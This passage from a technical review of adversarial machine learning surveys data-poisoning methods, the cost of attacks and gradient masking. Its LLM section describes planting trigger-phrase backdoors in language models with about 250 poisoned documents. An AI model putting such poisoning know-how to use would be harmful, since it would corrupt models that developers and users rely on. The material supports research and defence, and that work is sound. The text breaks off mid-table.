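where H is the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the weights, and M is the mixed second derivative ∂²L_train/∂w∂x_p. Each entry of M gives the rate at which the poisoned point's pull on one weight changes as one of its pixels changes. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, point out that inverting H takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights. For a network with 450,000 weights, H alone would have about 200 billion entries.

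If the victim takes only one training step on the poisoned point, the attacker's gradient no longer contains the Hessian, but it still contains the mixed derivative M. With a learning rate of α, the new weights are w′ = w − α∇L_p(w), where L_p is the loss on the poisoned point, and the attacker's gradient is −αMᵀ∇L_clean(w′).

The three-feature classifier shows what the mixed derivative contributes. It has weights w = (2, −3, 1) and correctly gives the input x = (0.5, 0.1, 0.2) a positive score of 0.9. Suppose that it takes one step, with a large learning rate of 1.5, on a point x_p that the attacker has labelled negative. The score of x then becomes

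0.9 − 1.5 σ(w·x_p)(x_p·x)

The attacker wants σ(w·x_p)(x_p·x) to be as large as possible, and its gradient with respect to x_p is

σ(w·x_p) x + σ(w·x_p)(1 − σ(w·x_p))(x_p·x) w

The term in x makes the poisoned point resemble the attacker's target input. The term in w increases the classifier's confidence that the poisoned point is positive, so the negative label causes a larger correction. If the attacker starts with a copy of x, the gradient is about (0.479, −0.114, 0.204). Steps of 0.1 along the signs of this gradient, with clipping, give the following results.

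| Poisoned point, labelled negative | Score of x after the update |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| (0.5, 0.1, 0.2), a copy of x | 0.58 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.3), after one step | 0.46 |
| (1, 0, 1), after eight steps | −0.10 |

The wrong label alone leaves the classifier correct on x. The optimized point makes it wrong.

### One mislabelled digit in a hundred

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, avoided the large Hessian by using the fact that a support vector machine's boundary depends only on the training points that lie on its margin or violate it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that all other points have a coefficient of zero. If the poisoned point moves so little that no training point enters or leaves the margin, the conditions for an optimal boundary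 form a small system of linear equations. Solving it gives exactly how the trained model changes.

The attack copies a digit from one class, gives it the other class's label and moves it along the gradient in small fixed steps. After each step it retrains the model, reusing the previous solution to save time, and stops when the loss on the attacker's validation set hardly changes. For a linear model, that loss can keep growing as the point moves further, so the attack needs a limit on how far the point can move.

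Biggio, Nelson and Laskov tested linear machines on three pairs of MNIST digits, 7 against 1, 9 against 8 and 4 against 0, with 100 training digits per pair. In the runs they show, one poisoned digit raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began with a mislabelled digit, so the lower figures include the effect of a random wrong label, and the increase came from using the gradient to alter the digit. The changes were easy to see. For example, the lower stroke of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened to look more like a 1.

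One poisoned digit is a large share of a training set of a hundred, and the results varied a lot between runs. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the training data and chooses the label. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that attackers often can't choose the label in practice. For example, a spammer can send any message but can't decide how the recipients will label it.

### Two methods for neural networks

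Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, tried the same approach on neural networks. They considered models that keep retraining on data they collect, such as speech recognizers on small devices. Their attacker knows the network's structure and every weight, and can insert any image with any label.

They derived the chain rule for a single update, arrived at the mixed second derivative and judged it too difficult to compute with a formula or by backpropagation. Their direct gradient method estimates the effect of each pixel by trial:

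1. Take an image from the training data and give it a wrong label.
2. Update the trained network on this image and measure the new network's loss on a group of clean images.
3. Change one pixel slightly, inject the image again and measure the clean loss again. The difference in loss, divided by the change in the pixel, estimates that pixel's derivative.
4. Repeat this for every pixel, then move each pixel a fixed distance in the direction of its derivative's sign, as FGSM does.
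5. Return to step 2 until the clean loss hardly changes.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so one round takes 785 updates, each followed by a forward pass over the whole clean group. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a round takes 3,073 updates.

Yang and colleagues' generative method replaces this loop with an autoencoder, a network that has learned to reproduce images. The autoencoder generates a poisoned image, and the target network makes one update on it. The attacker then measures the loss on the clean images and the gradient of that loss with respect to those images. The attacker weights the gradient based on the change in loss since the previous round, rewarding poisoned images that did more damage and penalizing those that did less. The weighted gradient is used to train the autoencoder, which then generates the next poisoned image. Yang and colleagues took the idea from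 generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce data using feedback from another.

They write that this procedure computes the second derivative implicitly, which is doubtful. The gradient they send back describes how to alter the clean images, not how the poisoned image changed the weights. Only the change in loss between rounds connects a proposal with the damage it did. The method looks more like a guided search than a faster way to compute the same gradient.

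Yang and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with 64 hidden units and 96.82% accuracy, and a CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and 71.20% accuracy. They ran both methods on a GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card. The times below are averages for generating one poisoned image, and the accuracies are the lowest each method reached.

| Data | Clean images in the group | Direct: time and accuracy | Generative: time and accuracy | Speed-up |
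|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 345.85 s, 8.84% | 3.88 s, 16.59% | 89 times |
| | 100 | 36.18 s, 9.64% | 3.41 s, 17.03% | 11 times |
| | 10 | 4.18 s, 9.67% | 3.84 s, 16.41% | 1.09 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 3,447.8 s, 20.51% | 14.40 s, 20.74% | 239 times |
| | 100 | 580.70 s, 20.91% | 11.69 s, 20.88% | 50 times |
| | 10 | 259.60 s, 20.81% | 12.56 s, 23.40% | 21 times |

With a single poisoned image, the direct method made the MNIST network no better than guessing, which is right about 10% of the time with ten labels.

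### What the speed-up and the damage depend on

Later writers remember the generative method's 239-fold speed-up over the direct method, and the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) repeats it, but it holds only for the largest group of clean images. The direct method slows down as the group grows because it passes the whole group through the network again for every pixel, yet the larger group does almost no extra damage. On CIFAR-10, going from 10 clean images to 1,000 multiplied the time by 13 and lowered accuracy from 20.81% to 20.51%. A sensible attacker would therefore use 10 images, in which case the generative method's best comparable run on CIFAR-10 is about 22 times faster, while on MNIST it saves a third of a second and does less damage.

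The baseline is also slow for an avoidable reason. The attacker needs only the product of M and a known vector v, the clean loss's gradient with respect to the weights. Muñoz-González and colleagues give a formula for such products that never builds M:

Mᵀv ≈ (∇ₓL_p(w + hv) − ∇ₓL_p(w)) / h

Here h is a small number and ∇ₓL_p is the ordinary input gradient of the poisoned image. Automatic differentiation can compute the same product exactly, using a method from 1994. One round would then need a forward and a backward pass over the clean group, plus a few passes for a single image, instead of 785 or 3,073 forward passes over the group. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, this cuts the time by a factor of roughly 260 on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10 when the group is large. These are rough estimates, but a direct method implemented this way would probably be at least as fast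 as the autoencoder.

One image in a normal training set can't do this much harm. Yang and colleagues plotted accuracy after each round, and with a group of 100 it had already fallen by a quarter, to about 70%, after the update on the initial image, an ordinary digit with a wrong label that had not yet been optimized. The update must have been far stronger than a normal training step, in which one example among tens of thousands hardly moves the weights. The network also received no clean data afterwards that might have repaired it. Yang and colleagues concede that continuous retraining of a much larger network could weaken the attack.

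The experiments show that an attacker can find an image that does great harm to a small trained network in one strong update, but not that one image can ruin a network trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned data.

### A detector that watches the loss

Yang and colleagues also propose a defence. The victim records the loss on each incoming training example and counts a warning whenever it exceeds a threshold. After enough warnings, the victim checks the model's accuracy on validation data and raises an alarm if the accuracy is abnormal. Otherwise, the victim resets the count to zero. The defence adds little computation because training already computes the loss. On MNIST, every poisoned image produced a clearly larger loss than any normal image.

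That gap is unsurprising, because an accurate model has a high loss on any image with a wrong label. Accidental labelling mistakes would therefore trigger warnings too. The detector offers little protection at the start of training, because it needs a model that is already accurate. If the victim waits for several warnings before checking accuracy, a single poisoned image passes without a check, and one image was enough for the attack to work in these experiments. Yang and colleagues call the countermeasure preliminary, and they didn't test it against an attacker who knows about the threshold and keeps the loss below it.

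### Going back through the steps of training

Muñoz-González and colleagues published a more faithful method the same year. It uses a fixed number of gradient descent steps in place of the condition that training has finished, and differentiates through all of them, starting from the last. Storing the weights from every step would take too much memory, so the algorithm recovers them by reversing each update as it works backwards. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, and 60 to 200 steps were enough in their experiments. Every change to a poisoned point still requires another partial training run, and Ramirez and colleagues identify this computation as the method's drawback.

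The attack worked well on small models. With 100 training emails, poisoning 15% of the data raised the error rate of linear spam filters to as much as 30%, and that of a network with ten hidden units to 25%. On MNIST, poisoning less than 6% of the data almost doubled the error rate of logistic regression. In a targeted test, poisoning less than 4% raised the error rate on the digit 8 from about 20% to 50%, mostly by making the model misclassify 8s as 3s.

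Poisoning had much less effect on a convolutional network than on logistic regression. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained a network with more than 450,000 weights on 1,000 digits from three classes and added ten poisoned points. The error rate rose slightly, but not significantly. The same number of points raised the error rate of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random wrong labels raised it only to 2.1%. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, destroyed a network with a single image. The most likely reason for the difference is that Muñoz-González and colleagues' network learned from the clean and poisoned points together. Their test was small, with five repetitions, and they present it as a proof of concept.

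### Poisons with correct labels

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, derived the same gradient using influence functions, a tool from statistics. An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one training point changed slightly. Its formula contains the same inverse Hessian and mixed derivative, and Koh and Liang say that their attack is mathematically equivalent to the one from 2012. They made it practical by approximating products with the inverse Hessian and retraining only the last layer of an Inception v3 network.

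Koh and Liang also left the labels unchanged. Their network, trained on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish, classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they tried to cause an error by making imperceptible changes to training images. Changing one training image worked for 57% of them, changing two for 77%, and changing ten for all but one. The changes were so small that every altered image still rounded to the same 8-bit image as the original, so saving it as an ordinary image file would have erased them. The result is therefore more a finding about the model's sensitivity than a usable attack.

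Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, dropped the gradient through training altogether. Their attacker wants one particular test image t to get the wrong label. The attack starts from an image b that really belongs to the wanted class and minimizes

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives the features in the network's last layer before the output. The result looks like b to a person, who labels it correctly, but lies next to t in feature space. When the last layer learns the poisoned image's label, it tends to give t the same one. This feature collision needs only ordinary input gradients. On the dog and fish task, one poisoned image succeeded for all 1,099 test images, and average accuracy on the others fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

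Shafahi and colleagues warn that such a success rate isn't generally possible. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit all of them, including the poisoned one. When they trained all layers of a CIFAR-10 network, a single poisoned image failed because the early layers changed so that it moved back among the others of its class, while t stayed where it was. With about 50 poisoned images, each containing a faint copy of t, the attack succeeded at most 60% of the time.

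Another weakness of feature collision is that images that match t in one network's feature space may be far from it in another's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes an attack that optimizes several poisoned images against several networks at once, so that the images surround t in feature space and t's features are a weighted average of theirs.

### Matching gradients

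Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, returned to networks that learn from scratch. Their attack starts from the weight gradient g_t that would teach a trained network the wrong label for the target image. It then alters a small set of correctly labelled training images so that their combined weight gradient g_p points the same way, by minimizing

1 − (g_t·g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

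If the two gradients stay aligned during training, every step that fits the poisoned images also moves the network towards giving the target the wrong label. The attacker has to differentiate a weight gradient with respect to the images. Yang and colleagues had judged this mixed second derivative too difficult, but automatic differentiation software computes it with one extra differentiation per step. The attack uses neither the Hessian nor a simulated training run.

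An earlier attack, MetaPoison, simulates a few steps of training on 24 networks, and Geiping and colleagues estimate that poisoning ImageNet with it would take more than 500 GPU days. Their own attack took less than four GPU hours, about 3,000 times less. It altered 0.05% of the training images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and succeeded against a newly trained ResNet-18 in 80% of cases.

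The attack's success depends on how the victim trains. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded every time when the victim trained on unmodified images, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim randomly shifted and flipped the images, as most people do. Simulating the shifts and flips while making the poisoned images raised the success rate to 91%. Filters that look for unusual training points did little better than guessing, because the poisoned images were distributed like clean ones. Differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the effect of any one example, did help, but bringing the success rate below 15% lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

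### The same attacks under common conditions

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that such dependence on the set-up is common. They recreated the original tests of four attacks, then changed one condition at a time. When the victim used the usual optimizer and random flips and crops, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, and that of the attack from 2019 fell from 88% to 19%. Mirroring the target image cut feature collision's success rate to 7%, which matters for physical objects because they never look exactly the same twice.

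They then ran six attacks on common tasks with an epsilon of 8/255. The table gives success rates as percentages. In the transfer column, the victim trains only the last layer, using features the attacker knows.

| Attack | Original set-up | CIFAR-10, transfer | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Convex polytope (the 2019 attack) | 88 | 33 | 0.67 | 0 |
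| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | not recreated | 85 | 2.33 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | not recreated | not tested | 26 | 32 |

The two backdoor attacks also add a small patch to the test image. Only Witches' Brew did well on both tasks when the victim network was trained from scratch, and its success rate still depends on the victim. When Geiping and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 test, the basic version succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18, the type of network they had used to make the poisoned images, and 8% against VGG11.

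Schwarzschild and colleagues also criticize the usual measure of an attacker's budget, the percentage of training data the attacker controls. When they kept this percentage at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed with no consistent trend, and the ranking of attacks changed too. A paper on poisoning should therefore report the percentage, the number of poisoned points and the size of the training set. It should also state whether the victim trains from scratch, fine-tunes or makes a single update.

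### Poisoned documents in language models

The difference between the number and the percentage of poisoned examples has become important for large language models, which learn from text on the public web. Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. For a large model this would be an enormous amount of text, which suggested that larger models are harder to poison.

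Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The backdoor didn't work with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

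In fine-tuning experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data for the Llama model from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Souly and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, however much clean data comes in between. In support, they found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were packed into the same training batches.

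None of these poisons required the attacker to compute a gradient. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, so whoever writes a document also supplies its labels. The attacker can also put the trigger into the prompt later. The elaborate methods for images solve a harder problem, in which the labels are correct and the test image is unaltered. But Souly and colleagues cite 2025 work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who did use gradients to design training text that teaches a language model responses to particular prompts without containing those responses.

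Souly and colleagues tested two behaviours in pretraining, producing gibberish and switching from English to German. Both are simple to learn, and more complex behaviour may need more poisoned documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that developers carry out before release, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive.

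## How long each attack takes

In 2017, making one poisoned image could take nearly an hour, because every trial involved updating the network. Attacks on a trained network are usually much faster, but some take over 100,000 times as much computation as others. Most of the difference comes from how often each attack computes the input gradient.

### Counting gradients

The number of gradients an attack needs doesn't depend on the computer, so readers can estimate the attack's running time by multiplying that number by the time one gradient takes on their own network.

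FGSM computes one gradient per image. The basic iterative method computes 10 to 20 in the settings used by Kurakin and colleagues, and the L-BFGS attack computes about 3,000. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool usually reaches a wrong label in fewer than three steps. It computes a gradient for every label at each step, so it usually needs at most about 30 gradients per image on a ten-label problem.

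The Carlini–Wagner attack computed up to 200,000 gradients in its longest tests, but 20,000 would usually have been enough to come within 5% of the best result. Carlini and Wagner report that 92% of runs got that close in the first 1,000 of the 10,000 steps for each constant.

Running time is nearly proportional to the number of gradients computed when everything else stays the same. On a language model with 4 billion parameters, Ciosek and colleagues generated 5.1 perturbed inputs per second with FGSM, 2.6 with two steps of PGD, 1.0 with five and 0.5 with ten. Computing even a single gradient can be a bottleneck at this size. Predicting the gradient instead raised the rate to 60.5 per second, though part of that gain came from stopping the forward pass early rather than from skipping the backward pass.

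### Time and perturbation size in the DeepFool paper

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared three attacks by running time and perturbation size. Each cell below gives the time for one image in seconds, followed by the average L2 length of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's L2 length.

| Network and data | FGSM | DeepFool | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20 ms, 1.0 | 110 ms, 0.20 | over 4 s, 0.25 |
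| Fully connected, MNIST | 10 ms, 0.39 | 50 ms, 0.11 | over 2 s, 0.12 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 180 ms, 0.12 | 1,100 ms, 0.023 | over 50 s, 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 50 ms, 0.13 | 220 ms, 0.030 | over 7 s, 0.039 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 50 ms, 0.035 | 510 ms, 0.0027 | not reported |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 80 ms, 0.047 | 800 ms, 0.0019 | not reported |

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 times come from a mid-2015 MacBook Pro that did not use a graphics processor (GPU), and the ImageNet times come from a GTX 750 Ti, a desktop GPU. The difference in hardware is why FGSM took 50 ms on both a small LeNet and the much larger CaffeNet.

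On the Network in Network model, FGSM was six times as fast as DeepFool, but its perturbations were about five times as large in Euclidean norm. On GoogLeNet, it was ten times as fast and its perturbations were about 25 times as large. On LeNet for MNIST, the FGSM perturbation had the same norm as the image. The difference in perturbation size was smaller when both attacks used the max norm, for which FGSM is designed. FGSM's perturbations on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were then only two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

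The L-BFGS attack took more than 30 times as long as DeepFool on every network tested with both, and its perturbations were slightly larger. However, the L-BFGS attack lets the attacker choose which wrong label the network outputs.

Two DeepFool steps with ten labels take 20 gradients, but DeepFool took only four to six times as long as FGSM on the ten-label problems. This is probably partly because the gradients for different labels can share one forward pass. On ImageNet, DeepFool took ten times as long as FGSM. Computing gradients for all 1,000 labels would have taken far longer, so the attack evidently considered only a few of them.

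### Why times in seconds mislead

Carlini and Wagner did not publish exact running times because "an unfair comparison is worse than no comparison". They had written their L2 attack to run on hundreds of images at once, which made it 10 to 100 times faster, but had not done the same for their max-norm attack. They had also made an existing implementation of another attack 50 times faster without affecting its accuracy. Differences in running time would therefore have partly reflected how much each implementation had been optimized. They reported only that their L2 and max-norm attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than the iterative method.

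In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues used Nvidia V100 GPUs to time attacks with and without batching. PGD with 1,000 steps took 281.8 seconds in batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images and 10.0 seconds with one image at a time. These appear to be times per batch, since a V100 couldn't process the whole test set that quickly. If so, batching cut the time per image from 10 seconds to 2.2. Researchers who run their own attack in batches and the baseline on single images could therefore report a four- or fivefold speed-up that comes only from batching.

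The choice of network can affect the running time even more. The same PGD code, with about the same number of passes, took 2.8 seconds per batch on a network with a certified defence, a hundredth of the time above.

Run time also varies widely between implementations of the same attack. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, every FGSM implementation made about 40 forward and 20 backward passes, but the time ranged from 1.4 seconds in the TorchAttacks library to 18.4 seconds in DeepRobust.

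| DeepFool implementation | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time | Optimality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 4 | 24 | 32.9 s | 67.2% |
| Foolbox library | 81 | 80 | 21.2 s | 67.2% |
| ART library | 334 | 1,666 | 296.9 s | 47.9% |

The original code made the fewest passes but was slower than Foolbox, probably because it processes images one at a time. Planning a large experiment therefore requires measured running times as well as gradient counts.

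Early stopping makes an attack's running time depend on its target. DeepFool stops when the label changes, so it finishes quickly on a network that is easy to fool. The max-norm version in Foolbox made about 100 forward and 100 backward passes on one defended network and nearly 400 of each on another. PGD usually runs for a fixed number of steps, so it takes equally long on easy and hard images. A paper that times both attacks only on undefended networks will make DeepFool look faster than it would be on defended ones. Early stopping may save little time in a batch unless the code removes images as the attack succeeds on them, because the batch runs until its hardest image is finished.

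Measuring robust accuracy at several values of epsilon takes longer with a fixed-budget attack than its time per run suggests. A PGD run gives the robust accuracy at only one epsilon, so a curve with five values takes five runs, while one run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve. FGSM is an exception among fixed-budget attacks because it can reuse one gradient for every epsilon. AttackBench still computes 20 gradients per image for FGSM because its search over epsilon restarts every attack at each value it tries.

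### From under a minute to 150 hours

In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) timed four attacks on the same 500 CIFAR-10 test images, using one GPU and an undefended network. Their own attack divides the input space into regions where a ReLU network is exactly linear and searches them one by one for the smallest perturbation. The last two columns give the robust accuracy under each attack at two L2 epsilons, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

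| Attack | Time for 500 images | Epsilon 0.2 | Epsilon 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | under 1 minute | 51.2% | 20.8% |
| PGD, 10,000 restarts | about 18 hours per epsilon | 42.2% | 14.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, up to 100,000 steps per constant | 55 hours | 43.2% | 9.2% |
| Linear-region attack | 150 hours | 43.4% | 9.8% |

PGD takes longer than the Carlini–Wagner attack to produce the paper's full robust accuracy curve, which covers five values of epsilon. A single PGD run appears to be three times as fast as the Carlini–Wagner attack, but the curve requires five PGD runs, which take about 90 hours in total.

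Much of this time made little difference to the results. PGD from a single starting point, which takes a ten-thousandth of the computation, gave robust accuracies of 44.0% and 18.2% at the two epsilons, and the other 9,999 starts lowered these by only 1.8 and 3.6 percentage points. Allowing the Carlini–Wagner attack 100,000 steps instead of 10,000 changed its results by at most 0.2 points on this network. The 150-hour attack was not the strongest at either epsilon, but it was by far the strongest on an MNIST network trained to resist max-norm attacks. At an L2 epsilon of 2, it reduced that network's robust accuracy to 3.2%, while the best of the other attacks reduced it to 53.6%.

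PGD took 18 hours for 500 images, or about 130 seconds per image. Each restart had 40 steps, which makes 400,000 gradients per image, so each gradient took about 0.3 ms. The Carlini–Wagner attack tried 40 constants and could have used up to 4 million gradients per image, which would have taken 180 hours at the same speed. It finished in 55 hours, so it probably stopped early in most of its searches.

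### Testing 10,000 images

The AttackBench figures imply that computing one gradient for one image takes about 2.2 ms for a large network on a V100 in batches of 128. Computing one gradient for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images therefore takes about 22 seconds, and attacks that need more gradients per image take proportionally longer.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Time for 10,000 images |
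|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 22 seconds |
| Basic iterative method, epsilon 8 | 10 | 3.7 minutes |
| DeepFool, three steps | 30 | 11 minutes |
| PGD, 100 steps and 20 restarts | 2,000 | 12 hours |
| L-BFGS, 20 constants, 150 iterations each | 3,000 | 18 hours |
| Carlini–Wagner, 20 constants, 1,000 steps each | 20,000 | 5.1 days |
| Carlini–Wagner, 20 constants, 10,000 steps each | 200,000 | 51 days |

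The table assumes full batches and no early stopping. It probably underestimates the time for the L-BFGS attack, which is hard to run in batches because the optimizer chooses a different step length for each image. At the unbatched speed of 10 ms per gradient, the attack would take three and a half days. The times for the iterative method and PGD are for one epsilon, and those for the Carlini–Wagner attack are for one target label. Trying all nine wrong labels to find the easiest would take nine times as long.

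Testers can shorten these times without weakening the attack. The attack runs on each image separately, so 50 GPUs would finish the longest run in about a day. Testers can also attack a random sample of 1,000 images, which takes a tenth of the time. If robust accuracy is near 50%, the estimate from this sample has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Running a strong attack on the sample is more informative than running FGSM on the whole test set, because FGSM can overstate robust accuracy by much more than the sampling error.

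### Current attacks and hardware

Recent timings often come from research on transfer, where attackers make examples on a substitute model. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) gives average times per image over 100 images, attacked one at a time on a V100 with ResNet-50 as the substitute. GI-FGSM, an iterative relative of FGSM that uses momentum, took 0.53 seconds, and ANDA, another gradient attack, took 1.59 seconds. P2FA, which perturbs the network's internal features, took 22.71 seconds. The paper's own method, which alters an image through a generative model's compressed code, took 38.14 seconds, and DiffAttack, which generates the altered image with a diffusion model, took 68.42 seconds.

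These times would fall with batching. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports that the momentum version of iterative FGSM processed 43.5 images per second on ResNet-50 with a default batch size of 64, or 23 ms per image, and 27.0 per second on ViT-B, a vision transformer, with batches of 32. The 23 ms is less than a twentieth of GI-FGSM's 0.53 seconds, though the attacks are not identical and the hardware may differ. ANDA can't be sped up this way because its algorithm works only with a batch size of 1.

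The two fastest attacks in a comparison on newer hardware were also variants of FGSM. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) timed attacks on an Nvidia L40 and an RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell. The basic form of its own attack, which makes 360 queries to the target, came third and was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as DiffAttack. The FGSM variants' images scored worse than its own on a standard measure of image quality. A newer attack may therefore be slower because it aims for more natural-looking images, which times alone don't show.

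### When speed matters

Speed matters most when the attack runs during training. Kurakin and colleagues trained on 50 machines for about 150,000 steps and replaced half of the 32 images in each machine's batch with adversarial ones. Ordinary training computes one gradient per image, so using a single-step attack on half the images takes about 1.5 times as much computation per training step. A ten-step attack takes about six times as much, and a 20-step attack about 11 times. Kurakin and colleagues also tried iterative examples and described them as "computationally costly".

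*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares loss functions across several models in a large sweep of experiments. One run of a 100-step attack took 5 to 10 minutes on MNIST and 15 to 60 minutes on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. All the experiments together took 150 to 200 hours on one RTX 2080 Ti. With 10,000 steps per run, the same comparison would take about two years on that card.

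Time is not a problem for an attacker with one image to alter. Carlini and Wagner write that no attack they tested took more than a few minutes on any image, and that all of them were fast enough for a real attacker. Even without batching, at 10 ms per gradient, 20,000 gradients take less than four minutes and 200,000 take just over half an hour. A defender who tests only with FGSM to save time therefore assumes a time limit that most attackers don't have.

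## How to judge a model that withstands an early attack

When an attack fails on an image, either the model has no adversarial example within epsilon, or it has one that the attack didn't find. The failure is evidence of robustness only if the attack would probably have found an example if one existed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares a claim of robustness to a theorem, which readers should doubt until they see a convincing proof.

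### How defensive distillation stopped the early attacks

Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same size, with a softmax that first divides the logits by a constant T, known as the temperature:

1. Train the first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record the probabilities it gives.
3. Train the second network to reproduce those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
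4. Use the second network with the temperature set to 1.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than plain labels. A 7 that looks a little like a 1 might get 80% for 7 and 20% for 1. Training on these probabilities was meant to reduce overfitting and remove the blind spots where, according to one theory, adversarial examples lie.

The defense looked excellent in the original tests, which used JSMA, an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. On MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100.

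Carlini and Wagner traced the failures of several attacks to the size of the logits. During training, the second network's logits are divided by 100 before the softmax, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. They are not divided at test time. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. With logits this large, the softmax gives the top label a probability of almost exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a label whose logit is more than about 104 below the top one gets a probability of exactly zero.

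In the three-feature classifier from earlier sections, for example, multiplying the weights by 100 raises the score of x from 0.9 to 90 but does not move the boundary, so changing each feature by 0.15 still reaches it. The input gradient is (σ(s) − 1)w, and σ(90) differs from 1 by only about 10⁻³⁹. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, σ(90) rounds to 1 and the gradient becomes (0, 0, 0), so FGSM leaves the input unchanged at every epsilon. In exact arithmetic, FGSM would work as well as before, because it uses only the signs of the gradient.

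The L-BFGS attack stopped working for the same reason. It uses the loss for a chosen wrong label, and the exact gradient of that loss isn't small, since it is roughly the difference between the gradients of two logits. Software loses this gradient when it computes the softmax first and rounds the chosen label's probability to zero. When Carlini and Wagner computed the loss directly from the logits, L-BFGS worked again. They add that dividing the logits by the temperature before the softmax would also fix the attack.

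Carlini and Wagner's own attacks succeeded on every image they tried. With random target labels, the average L2 perturbation was 2.2 on distilled MNIST networks and 1.76 on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.60 on distilled networks and 0.33 on ordinary ones. They conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the perturbations nearly doubled, though they were still very small. Raising the distillation temperature had made JSMA fail, but it did not make the networks more robust. Across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest adversarial example their attack found.

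FGSM fails at first because the gradients are zero. Dividing the logits by the temperature lets L-BFGS succeed but not FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner write that they can't explain why. A tester who made this change and then used only FGSM would have wrongly concluded that the defence worked.

### Other ways to lose the gradient

Distillation is one case of gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe three ways in which a defence's design can cause it:

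- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices at test time.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit, usually because the defence runs a long chain of computations.

Masking can also arise by accident, for example when a model trains on single-step adversarial examples.

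The three researchers examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and partly broke the seventh, where they succeeded on 45% of images. The other two defences used adversarial training, and their claims held up. The table gives one broken defence of each kind, with a max-norm epsilon of 0.031 for the new attack.

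| Defence | Problem | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
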